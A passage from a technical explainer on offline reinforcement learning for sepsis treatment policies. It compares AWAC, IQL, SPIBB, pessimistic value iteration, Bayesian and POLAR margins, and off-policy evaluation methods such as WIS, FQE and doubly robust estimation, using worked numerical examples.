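The squared distance can favor a dose that no doctor gave. Suppose half the doctors give 200 mL of fluid in some state and the other half give 1,000 mL. The cloning term on its own is smallest at 600 mL, so the Q-value has to be accurate there, even though the records contain nothing to check it against. A fixed list of treatments avoids this problem because a classifier can give each of the two doses a probability of one half.

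### Copying the better decisions more often

Advantage-weighted actor-critic, or AWAC, also learns by imitation, but it gives some charts more weight than others. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, begin with the KL constraint and derive a way to satisfy it without a model of the behaviour policy. The actor learns to predict the recorded treatments, and each chart counts in proportion to

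$$\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

*V(s)* is the average value of the state under the current policy, and *Q* − *V* is the treatment's advantage. In the four-treatment example with α at 10, a chart in which the doctors withheld both drugs counts 4.5 times as much as a chart with fluid alone. There are 12 times as many fluid-only charts, so the policy still gives fluid alone a higher probability. The resulting probabilities match those under the KL penalty because each treatment already appears in the charts as often as clinicians chose it.

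Nair and colleagues designed AWAC to train robots on old data and then let them improve through practice. Methods with an explicit behaviour model became too cautious as new data arrived, because the model fitted the new data poorly. That problem is smaller with a fixed set of hospital records, since researchers fit the model only once. AWAC still has a weakness there, because its critic calculates targets with treatments drawn from the current policy, and a neural network policy can give some probability to treatments absent from the charts.

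Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, removes those treatments from the calculation. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over all treatments with a value that the network learns from recorded treatments alone. It minimises two losses in turn:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|\eta - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\right]$$

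$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first loss, the expectile loss, weights errors in both directions equally when η is 0.5, so *V* becomes the average Q-value of the recorded treatments. When η is 0.9, an error counts nine times as much if the Q-value is above *V* as if it is below, which pulls *V* up toward the Q-values of the better treatments.

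In the four-treatment example, *V* is 83.1 when η is 0.5, 87.1 at 0.9 and 94.6 at 0.99. It approaches 97, the highest recorded Q-value, as η approaches 1. Both losses use only state-treatment pairs that occur in the charts, so the network never has to estimate a value for a treatment that no similar patient received. The policy then comes from weighted imitation, as in AWAC.

IQL needs two losses because outcomes depend partly on luck. If the expectile were applied directly to outcomes, a patient who recovered by luck would pull the value up, even if her treatment was no better than the others. The second loss, an ordinary squared error, reduces this effect by averaging over patients who received the same treatment. If only three patients received it, the average still reflects mostly luck, and a high η lets that luck raise the value. IQL avoids guessing about unrecorded treatments, but lucky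 results from rarely recorded ones can still inflate its values.

Lowering η gives more protection but less improvement. At 0.5, IQL learns the value of the clinicians' policy and improves on it only once, when it extracts the final policy. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods limited to one such improvement did well on simple walking tasks but very poorly in mazes, where a robot had to join good stretches of different routes. The medical equivalent would be combining good early fluid treatment from some charts with well-timed vasopressors from others.

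### Falling back on the clinicians where records are few

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) checks whether the records contain enough cases of each treatment in each state. Where they don't, the new policy gives the treatment exactly as often as the clinicians did. It assigns the remaining probability in that state to the treatment with the highest Q-value among those with enough cases.

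Suppose the four-treatment state contains 60 patients, of whom 36 received fluid alone, 15 the combination, 6 noradrenaline alone and 3 neither. With a threshold of 10 patients, noradrenaline alone and neither keep their probabilities of 10% and 5%, and the combination receives the other 85%. The value carried back to earlier decisions is 84.9. The doubtful estimate of 97 has a weight of only 5% in that value, the same as its probability under the clinicians' policy.

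With ten times as many patients, all four treatments pass. If the estimate for withholding both drugs is still 97, SPIBB then withholds both from everyone, because the estimate now comes from 30 patients. BCQ would exclude that treatment at either sample size, because its share is still 5%.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) compares this rule with a variant that can lower the probability of a poorly supported treatment but never raise it. In the example with 60 patients, the variant would stop giving noradrenaline on its own, which has the lowest Q-value, and would give the combination 95% of the time. The safety guarantee covers the original rule, while the variant was designed to perform better in experiments.

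*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) proves that, with high probability, the original rule produces a policy that is at most a set margin ζ worse than the clinicians'. Leaving aside the new policy's estimated gain, which reduces the margin, *More for Less* (2023) gives the number of records required for each pair that the policy may change:

$$N = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

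|*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and treatments, *V*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible value and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, with values up to 100, γ at 0.99 and δ at 5%, a margin of 10 points would take about 17 billion records per pair. The whole dataset has about 246,000 windows.

The formula assumes the worst case and allows errors to build up over roughly 100 decisions, while a sepsis stay has at most 18. Using 18 still gives a threshold of more than 500 million. Experiments use far lower thresholds, such as 10, which limit the influence of very small samples but give no useful guarantee for a problem of this size.

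Counting also requires states that recur, but detailed patient measurements almost never repeat. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups similar states and counts treatments within each group, with thresholds of 5, 10 and 15. A coarse group may contain enough cases of a treatment even if none of those patients closely resembles the current patient.

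### Unrecorded treatments and the clinicians' own errors

The methods differ in whether they can recommend treatments that clinicians never chose, and in how much they rely on a model of clinicians' choices.

| Method | Can it recommend an unrecorded treatment? | How does it use the behaviour policy? |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ, fixed list | Only if the classifier wrongly gives it a large enough probability | A separate model decides which treatments are available |
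| KL penalty | Not if its estimated probability is exactly zero, but a network rarely outputs zero | A separate model usually sets the penalty |
| TD3+BC | Yes, including doses between two common ones | It compares its dose directly with the recorded ones |
| AWAC and IQL | Only if the policy network generalises to it from other patients | The charts used for imitation already reflect it |
| SPIBB | No, because it keeps the clinicians' probability of zero | It needs both their probabilities and the patient counts |

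BCQ is especially sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities near its threshold. If the classifier estimated the combination's probability at 17% instead of 25%, and correctly estimated fluid alone at 60%, the combination would fall just below the threshold and BCQ would go back to choosing fluid alone. Sun and Tang trained BCQ with two estimates of the behaviour policy, one from a neural network and one from similar patients, and the effect of the time step on their results depended on which estimate they used.

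Disagreement among clinicians can help a method learn because it lets the method compare treatments given in the same state. If half the patients in a state received each of two treatments, BCQ keeps both and the KL penalty is the same for either, so the choice between them depends on the outcomes. Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on data from an expert robot controller that chose 30% of its actions at random and had noise added to the rest. BCQ did much better than this noisy controller, while cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly. This was an easy case, though, because the errors were random and scattered around good decisions.

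A habit that most doctors share is harder to correct. Suppose doctors in some state give 95% of patients a large volume of fluid and 5% a small one, and the Q-values are 80 for the large volume and 90 for the small one. With τ at 0.3, BCQ excludes the small volume whether 3 patients received it or 3,000. With a KL penalty, the policy is more likely to choose the small volume than the large one if α is below 3.4, and CQL ranks the small volume first if α is below about 1.1. Neither cutoff depends on the number of patients. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB keeps the small volume at 5% if 3 patients received it, but gives it to everyone if 3,000 did.

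If no doctor ever gave the small volume, neither BCQ nor SPIBB can learn that it is better, however many patients the records contain. TD3+BC might recommend it, but only because a network extrapolated its value from other doses or other patients.

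## How do lower confidence bounds take account of how many patients there were?

SPIBB counts patients, but only against a cut-off. With a threshold of 10, it relies on an estimate from ten patients as fully as on one from ten thousand. A lower confidence bound (LCB) is an estimate minus a margin that shrinks gradually as the number of patients grows. The LCB rule chooses the treatment with the highest bound:

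$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\hat{Q}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)\right]$$

Here *Q̂* is the estimate from the records and Γ is the margin. For a single decision that ends in survival or death, Hoeffding's inequality provides a margin. It limits how far the average of *n* independent outcomes between 0 and 1 is likely to lie above the true average:

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound is too high with probability at most δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, which makes the margin 1.22 divided by the square root of *n*.

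| Treatment | Survivors | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 328 of 400 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The rule picks A, although B has a perfect record. B would overtake A only after 26 survivors in a row.

The margin also depends on the number of patients who received each treatment, whereas CQL's penalty depends only on their share. In the earlier example, 5% of patients received a small volume of fluid, with an estimated value of 90, compared with 80 for the large volume. If the 5% are 3 patients out of 60, the lower bounds are 19 for the small volume and 64 for the large one, so the rule chooses the large volume. If they are 3,000 out of 60,000, the bounds are 88 and 79, and the rule chooses the small volume. At this 5% share, the choice changes when 89 patients out of 1,780 have received the small volume.

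Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes, so its margins are wide. If five out of five patients survive, it gives a lower bound of 0.45 on the survival rate, while an exact calculation gives 0.55. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls Hoeffding-style margins overly pessimistic and favours Bernstein-style margins, which depend on how much outcomes vary. When 98% of patients survive, outcomes vary little and the margin can be much narrower. But when all five patients in a sample survive, the data show no variation, so a Bernstein bound calculated from them needs a second term to keep the margin from shrinking to zero.

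A 95% lower bound can be too high one time in twenty. The AI Clinician has 750 states and 25 treatments, which gives 18,750 bounds, so more than 900 could be too high, and choosing the highest bound tends to select those. For 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once, the margins must be about twice as wide, which lowers A's bound to 0.69 and B's to below zero.

### Carrying the margin back through a stay

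Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to a series of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), starts at the last decision and works backward. At decision *h* it calculates

$$\hat{Q}_h(s,a) = \hat{r}_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat{V}_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

The first term is the average recorded reward, and *P̂* is the share of patients in state *s* who moved to state *s′* after the treatment. *V̂* is the highest *Q̂* in the next state, so it already includes the deductions for later decisions. PEVI keeps every value between zero and the largest reward still possible.

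For the woman with pneumonia, the records for the third window include 297 patients who received the usual treatment, which has an estimated value of 85, and three who received the rare treatment, all of whom lived. Subtracting a 95% Hoeffding margin, which is wider when there are fewer patients, gives a lower bound of 78 for the usual treatment and 29 for the rare one. PEVI therefore carries 78 back to the second window, while plain Q-learning would carry back a value near 100.

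Methods that learn by trial and error often add the same margin to encourage exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as the reverse of this. The paper also covers pessimistic Q-learning, which subtracts the margin directly from the Q-values without estimating how patients move between states.

### Why the records need to cover only a good policy

PEVI's guarantee requires margins that, with high probability, are all at least as large as the errors in the corresponding estimates. The learned policy π̂ then falls short of the best policy π\* by at most

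$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

*H* is the number of decisions, and the average is over the states and treatments that patients would go through under the best policy. The loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The margins of all other treatments do not appear in this bound.

Suppose treatment A is truly the best but the rule picks B. B's true survival rate is at least B's lower bound, which is at least A's lower bound, since the rule picked B. A's lower bound is at most two margins below A's true survival rate. Choosing B therefore reduces the survival rate by at most twice A's margin of 0.06, or 12 percentage points, however few patients had received B. With a method that picks the highest estimate, the loss can be as large as both treatments' margins combined, which is 61 points here.

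Earlier theory usually assumed that the records cover all states and treatments well. For PEVI, they only have to cover the path of one good policy, a condition called partial coverage. The clinicians need not have followed that policy often. If they gave the better treatment, A, to 400 of 10,000 patients and a worse one to the rest, the LCB rule can still find A, while a policy cloned from the clinicians' choices would choose the worse treatment. But if the best treatment has few records, its margin is wide and the guarantee is weak.

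*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) measures partial coverage with a ratio *C*. For each state, it divides how often patients are in that state by how often the records show that state with the good policy's treatment. *C* is at least the largest of these ratios. If the records come from the good policy itself, *C* is 1. If clinicians gave its treatment to 5% of patients in some state, *C* is at least 20. For a single decision, the loss from states where the good treatment never appears in the records is at most 4*SC*/(9*N*), with *S* states and *N* records. With 750 states, a *C* of 20 and 246,000 windows, this limit is less than 3 percentage points of survival.

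Over a whole sepsis stay, the full guarantee is too weak to be informative. Even if all 330 windows in an average state contained the best treatment, a Hoeffding margin that holds for every pair at once would be about 14 points. Twice that margin, summed over 14 decisions, is roughly 400 points on a scale that ends at 100. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the guarantee in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of decisions and the number of features in the model.

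The theory assumes that a patient's reward and next state depend only on her recorded state and treatment, regardless of how her doctors chose that treatment. If the doctors acted on something the chart omits, adding more patients may only tighten the bound around a confounded value.

### Margins when no two patients match

Counts don't work for such detailed states, so for linear models Jin and colleagues use

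$$\Gamma(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes a state and treatment, Λ adds up the information from all records, and λ is a small constant. The margin is narrower when more records resemble the patient. If φ only marks which pair of state and treatment occurred, the margin becomes β/√(*n* + λ), so it depends on counts again.

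Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers estimate the margin in other ways. A *bootstrap* draws new datasets from the recorded patients, with repeats, and refits the model to each. An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and the spread of their predictions sets the margin. A *Bayesian posterior* begins with a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and updates it with the records. All three can be overconfident, as treatments A and B show:

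| How the 95% lower bound is obtained | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.76 | 0.45 | A |
| Bootstrap | 0.79 | 1.00 | B |
| Bayesian, with all survival rates equally plausible at first | 0.79 | 0.61 | A |
| Bayesian, with a prior worth 95 survivors and 5 deaths | 0.82 | 0.91 | B |

The bootstrap fails with five survivors because every sample drawn from them contains only survivors, so the estimated survival rate never varies. The Bayesian bound depends on the prior when data are few, which is when the margin matters most. For neural networks, researchers must also approximate the posterior, and common approximations tend to make it too narrow.

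Ensembles have a similar weakness. Five networks trained on the same five survivors may all predict survival near 100%, and because they agree, the margin around that lucky result is narrow. They can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction for treatments that no similar patient received. In the robot tests by Kumar and colleagues, even the lowest estimate from an ensemble was always too high.

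### A Bayesian answer to how large the margin should be

The theory behind PEVI does not specify the constant in β. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, tested several values on simulated patients with two possible treatments. PEVI's loss depended heavily on the constant. A small constant gave too little protection when data on one treatment were scarce, and a large constant penalised treatments too much when both had ample data.

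Their own method asks the user for a confidence level, usually 90% or 95%, in place of this constant. For a single decision it has four steps:

1. Fit a Bayesian model that predicts the reward from the patient's state and treatment. The model can be linear or a neural network.
2. Draw many sets of model parameters from the posterior, and keep those inside a region that contains 95% of its probability.
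3. For each state and treatment, use the lowest prediction among the remaining sets as the lower bound.
4. Choose the treatment with the highest lower bound.

When there are several decisions, the method works backward from the last one. It uses the highest lower bound at each decision as the reward for the decision before it. The state at each decision includes the patient's whole history.

The guarantee resembles PEVI's, since the loss depends only on the estimation error for the best treatment. It holds as the numbers of patients and draws grow without limit, and it assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the rewards correctly. When there are several decisions, the proof also assumes separate data for each. Different parameters must also give different predictions, a condition that neural networks generally violate because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters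 but not the predictions.

The margin also depends on the number of draws. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 draws and networks with two layers of 16 units, which have about a thousand parameters when the state contains 47 measurements. If predictions changed linearly with the parameters, the lowest prediction in the 95% region would be more than 30 standard deviations below the average, whereas the lowest of 10,000 draws is typically about four below. In a network of this size, the number of draws therefore limits the margin more than the confidence level does. That may make the method less cautious than its theory requires, but a margin of 30 standard deviations would probably be useless.

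The simulations covered one and two decisions, with two treatments, 500 to 3,000 patients and 50 repetitions. When one treatment was much more common than the other, both the Bayesian method and PEVI beat Q-learning without pessimism. When both were equally common, the Bayesian method did about as well as Q-learning, but in the one-decision test PEVI penalised too much, which lowered the value of its policy. With two decisions, the Bayesian neural network beat PEVI in every case, but this may be because the network was more flexible than the linear model PEVI used there.

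Zhou and colleagues describe their simulated doctors in two conflicting ways. In the main text, the doctors rarely give the worse treatment, but under a formula in the appendix they rarely give the better one. If the main text is right, a policy that imitated the doctors by always choosing their more common treatment would have been very hard to beat, and Zhou and colleagues did not include one.

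They also used real records from MIMIC-III, with 47 measurements, the usual 25 sepsis treatments and one or two decisions per patient. The reward was the negative SOFA score, which rises with organ failure, so a higher reward meant less organ failure. They trained on half the patients and used importance sampling on recorded patients to estimate the policies' rewards. Their chart, which doesn't give exact values, shows the Bayesian method with the highest estimated average reward, ahead of plain Q-learning and CQL. They did not run PEVI, and they ran CQL at its software's default setting. The right weight for CQL's penalty depends on the reward scale, so the result doesn't show that the Bayesian margin is better than a well-tuned CQL penalty.

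### POLAR and uncertain predictions about the patient

*POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the margin to a learned model of how patients change. It estimates the probabilities of a patient's next state from her whole history and current treatment, with a separate model for each decision. It then calculates a margin Γ for the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities. If the model predicts a 70% chance of improvement and the true chance is 60%, the difference is 0.2, because the chance of no improvement is also off by 0.1. The largest possible difference is 2.

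POLAR subtracts this margin from the reward at each decision *k*:

$$\tilde{r}_k(h_k,a_k) = \hat{r}_k(h_k,a_k) - c_k\,\Gamma_k(h_k,a_k)$$

In this formula, *h<sub>k</sub>* is the patient's history and *c<sub>k</sub>* sets the strength of the penalty. If survival is worth 100 points and *c<sub>k</sub>* is 100, a margin of 0.2 gives a penalty of 20 points.

The policy starts by giving all treatments equal probability. In each round, POLAR calculates Q-values in the penalised model and raises the probabilities of treatments with higher Q-values. If the patient model is linear, POLAR calculates the margin with a formula like PEVI's. Zhang and colleagues also use Gaussian processes, flexible models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the recorded cases.

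The guarantee assumes that the patient model has the right form, that the margins hold and that the records partially cover the best policy. It applies to the final policy, whereas some earlier guarantees covered only the average over training. In the linear case, the number of patients needed grows with *K*<sup>4</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>, where *K* is the number of decisions and ε is the acceptable loss. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many patients, and going from 3 decisions to the 18 in a full sepsis record takes almost 1,300 times as many. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in the worst case.

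Zhang and colleagues first tested POLAR on simulated patients with two measurements, three decisions and two treatments. They varied the number of patients from 50 to 20,000 and repeated each test 100 times. The simulated doctors gave the better treatment 95%, 75% or 55% of the time.

| Share given the better treatment | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| 95% | Every penalty tested beat no penalty, at all sample sizes |
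| 75%, with 200 patients | A *c* of 50 was best, no penalty did worse, and 100 was too cautious |
| 55% | A *c* of 0, 5 or 10 was best, while 50 and 100 did worse, especially with few patients |

As the number of patients grew, the margins shrank and the choice of *c* mattered less. With small samples, POLAR beat all five competing methods. One of them, a form of Q-learning that used the patient's history but no pessimism, matched POLAR at 100,000 patients. Two others were at a disadvantage because one ignored the patient's history and the other assumed that patients respond the same way at every decision. The better treatment was also the more common one in every setting, so with enough data a clone that followed the majority would have been close to optimal. Zhang and colleagues did not test this simple clone, but they did include a model-based imitation method, which did worse than POLAR.

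The real-data test used 16,265 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. It covered their first three decisions, with 43 measurements, 25 treatments and the negative SOFA score as the reward. Zhang and colleagues split the patients into random halves 200 times, each time training policies on one half and scoring them on the other by importance sampling. POLAR scored highest with a *c* of 20. Values of 5 and 10 also beat no penalty, while 50 did worse. The paper shows these scores only in charts. Zhang and colleagues compared the values of *c* on the same test patients they used for the final scores, so the best value's score may be slightly too high.

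In theory, *c* should be the largest total reward still possible. SOFA scores go up to 24, so without rescaling this would be 72 at the first decision, 48 at the second and 24 at the third. The best setting in the test was lower than all three. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing *c* by cross-validation, so the user has to tune how pessimistic POLAR is.

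## How is a policy scored, and its pessimism set, without trying it on patients?

A new policy would treat some patients differently from how their doctors did, and nobody knows how those patients would have fared. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) still estimates the policy's value from the records. Researchers use OPE first to choose among versions of a method, such as CQL with different values of α, and then to report how good the chosen version is.

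Low mortality among patients whose doctors happened to follow a policy is weak evidence that the policy is good. Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Such plots tend to form a U, with mortality lowest where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone, and also got U shapes. For vasopressors, those two curves were indistinguishable from the learned policy's. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap for any policy that mostly recommends small doses.

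### Reweighting the recorded patients

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) keeps the recorded outcomes and changes how much each patient counts. A patient counts more if the new policy was more likely than the clinicians to give her the treatments she received:

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

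Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of patient *i*, *T<sub>i</sub>* is the number of decisions in her stay and *G<sub>i</sub>* is her total reward. Suppose clinicians gave the same treatment as the woman with pneumonia received to 50%, 60% and 40% of patients in her first, second and third states. If the new policy would have made the same three choices, her weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 8.3, to make up for similar patients whom doctors treated differently. If the policy would have withheld noradrenaline in the second window, her weight is zero and her survival doesn't count toward the policy's score.

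With enough patients, WIS converges to the policy's true value if clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy recommends, researchers estimated *b* correctly, and the state includes everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcome.

Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. This removes a bias, but when Gottesman and colleagues tried it on sepsis records, the scores were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. WIS scores always stay within the range of the recorded outcomes, but if only one patient is left, the score is that patient's outcome, whatever the policy.

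A variant of weighted importance sampling (WIS) ranked the policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above all others, including the physicians' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted toward this policy's score, and they were less ill to begin with. With unlimited data, a few very sick untreated patients would get very large weights and correct the score, but a dataset of a few thousand contains hardly any such patients.

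The effective sample size (ESS) gives a warning when a few patients dominate:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the ESS equals the number of patients. If one patient has a weight of 9 and nine others each have a weight of 1, the ESS is 3.6. Gottesman and colleagues use the same name for the number of patients with nonzero weights, which is never below the ESS from the formula and can be far above it.

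### Eighteen decisions and 3,000 patients

Most of the methods described so far produce a deterministic policy, which recommends one treatment per state. A patient is then dropped from the score if the clinicians' treatment differs from the policy's even once. If the policy matches the clinicians 80% of the time at each decision, independently of the other decisions, it matches them at all 18 decisions with probability 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%. About 54 of 3,000 test patients would remain.

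| Agreement at each decision | Patients who match at all 18 | Approximate ESS after softening |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,192 | 1,415 |
| 80% | 54 | 109 |
| 65% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A policy that matches half the time would need about 260,000 test patients for one to be expected to match throughout. A calculated ESS can't be less than 1, so in practice the last policy would have an ESS of perhaps a few patients, who would supply nearly the whole score. The last column relates to a remedy described below.

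Real stays vary in length, and short ones are more likely to match a policy throughout, which adds a few patients to the score but skews it. Among 3,855 test patients, Gottesman and colleagues found an average of 25 who matched their learned policy throughout. Even a policy that always made the physicians' most common choice matched only 167. The 25 stayed for 3.7 windows on average, against 13 for all patients, so the score mostly reflected patients who had recovered or died quickly.

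### Softening and capping the weights

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe softening, the usual way to keep more patients. It gives the recommended treatment a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so no weight is exactly zero. A common value of ε is 0.01. Sun and Tang used 0.1 and divided it in proportion to the clinicians' probabilities, so each disagreement multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of reducing it to zero.

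The table's last column uses this second version. It doubles the usable information at 80% agreement, but at 50% there is still almost none. The score is also for a slightly different policy. Over 18 decisions, the softened 80% policy departs from the original policy's recommendations at least once in about 30% of stays, and the softened 50% policy in about 60%. Because these departures follow the clinicians' habits, they move the score toward the clinicians' value, making a harmful policy look better than it is and a good one look worse.

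Truncation caps large weights so that no single patient can dominate the score. Sun and Tang set the cap at 1.438 to the power of the number of decisions, which is about 690 for 18 decisions. Under the softened 50% policy, a patient whose treatment matched the policy at every decision would have an uncapped weight of about 104,000, and one with two disagreements would have a weight of 290. The cap reduces the first weight to about 690, so the second patient's weight rises from 0.3% of the first's to about 42%. This makes the score vary less, but also makes it depend heavily on patients who did not receive the recommended course of treatment.

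### Why pessimistic policies are easier to score

Pessimism raises the effective sample size (ESS) because it keeps a policy close to recorded practice. In the extreme case, a policy that exactly reproduces the clinicians' treatment probabilities gives every patient a weight of 1. Its score is the observed survival rate and its ESS is the full 3,000, so the estimate is as reliable as possible with these data, but the policy doesn't improve on the clinicians' decisions. A more reliable score is therefore not evidence of a better outcome.

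Bastani and colleagues prove a version of this for single decisions. They use a policy's expected z-score, its expected improvement over current practice divided by the standard error, to measure how easily a test could show that the policy is better. The policy with the highest z-score makes small changes to recorded practice. From there, any further gain in expected outcome lowers the z-score.

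Sun and Tang found a trade-off between weighted importance sampling (WIS) score and effective sample size (ESS) in sepsis records. They plotted the policies for which no other policy had both a higher WIS score and a higher ESS. The scores were close to 100 where the ESS was small, and they declined as it grew. Policies that depart further from clinicians' choices might save more patients, but luck would produce the same pattern. Mortality in these data was 5.9%, so a group of five patients would all survive 74% of the time even if the policy made no difference. One of the selected policies scored 96.9 on the test patients, compared with 94.1 for the clinicians, but its ESS was 2.2.

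### Predicting outcomes instead of reweighting them

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) needs no weights. It trains a new model of the Q-values for the policy under test, with targets

$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning would use the highest Q-value in the next state here, whereas FQE uses the value of whatever the tested policy would do. After enough rounds of training, the score is the average predicted value in the patients' first recorded states:

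$$\hat V_{\mathrm{FQE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_{i,1})\,\hat Q(s_{i,1},a)$$

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses every transition, including those from patients whose later treatment differed from the policy's, so it doesn't run out of usable data when stays are long. But it assumes that the model can represent the true Q-values, that the state contains enough information, and that the records cover the treatments the policy would give.

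If they don't, FQE extrapolates as Q-learning does. Suppose the policy withholds both drugs in the state where only 3 of 60 patients received neither. FQE must then estimate the value of withholding both from validation data that may contain one such patient or none. Unlike Q-learning, FQE takes no maximum, so it doesn't select for overestimates, but the policy may have picked this treatment because another network overestimated its value. FQE's network, with the same inputs and similar data, may well overestimate it too, which would make the policy's score too high. Tang and Wiens suggest that when researchers tune methods such as CQL, the scoring step should also rule out rare treatments.

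The usual error bars can miss this problem. For one of Sun and Tang's policies, the 95% interval was 93.5 to 97.9 for the WIS score and 94.7 to 94.9 for the FQE score, yet the FQE score itself was 94.4, outside its own interval. An interval this narrow probably reflects how similar the predictions are across patients rather than how accurate they are.

Doubly robust estimation starts from the predicted value and corrects it with the prediction errors on recorded patients:

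$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\hat V(s_{i,1})+\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\,w_{i,t}\left(r_{i,t}+\gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right)\right]$$

*V̂* is the average of *Q̂* under the policy, and *w<sub>i,t</sub>* is the patient's weight up to decision *t*. The weighted version divides this weight by the average weight at that decision. If the Q-values are right, the errors in the inner bracket average zero, and so do the corrections. If the weights are right, the corrections remove the model's bias as the data grow. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two has to be right, but neither helps when the state omits something the doctors acted on.

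With little overlap, the guarantee offers less protection than it seems to, because the corrections rely on the same few matching patients as WIS. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policy had a higher weighted doubly robust score than the physicians. The model behind that score was far too optimistic, and 25 patients were too few to correct it. When they used weights without a model, the scores varied more and the learned policy no longer appeared better.

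### Which score ranks policies best?

A score only has to rank the candidates correctly to be useful for choosing a setting. In an early test of this for health care, Tang and Wiens used a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. Each simulated patient was described by diabetes status and four vital signs. The eight treatments were combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and the reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death. They simulated 10,000 patients for training and another 10,000 for validation, using a policy that chose treatments at random.

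They trained 96 Q-networks that differed in size, learning rate and number of training rounds, from 1 to 32, so the test included choosing when to stop training. They then ranked the resulting policies with each score and repeated everything ten times. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| WIS | 0.74 |
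| Simulation with a learned patient model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, with FQE | 0.64 |
| Q-values from training | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust score did worse than both of the methods it combines, and the policy it ranked first was sometimes worse than the best policy by more than 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. With every score, though, one of the top five policies was nearly as good as the best. FQE also took the most computation, because each policy needs its own sequence of networks. Using WIS to shortlist 24 policies and FQE to rank only that shortlist worked at least as well as running FQE on all 96.

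These conditions favored FQE. Because treatment was random, the data covered every treatment well and FQE seldom had to extrapolate. The candidate policies also came from ordinary Q-learning, without pessimism. When Tang and Wiens instead generated the validation data with a nearly optimal policy, which tried fewer alternatives, the selected policies were generally slightly worse. Hospital records contain even less data where a learned policy departs from clinical practice, so the correlation of 0.89 should not be assumed to hold for them without checking.

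### Choosing α, the threshold and the stopping time

Many studies don't tune pessimism. Tang and Wiens observe that most work on health records had used settings fixed in advance. Fixing α in advance is hard to defend for CQL, because the right value depends on the reward scale.

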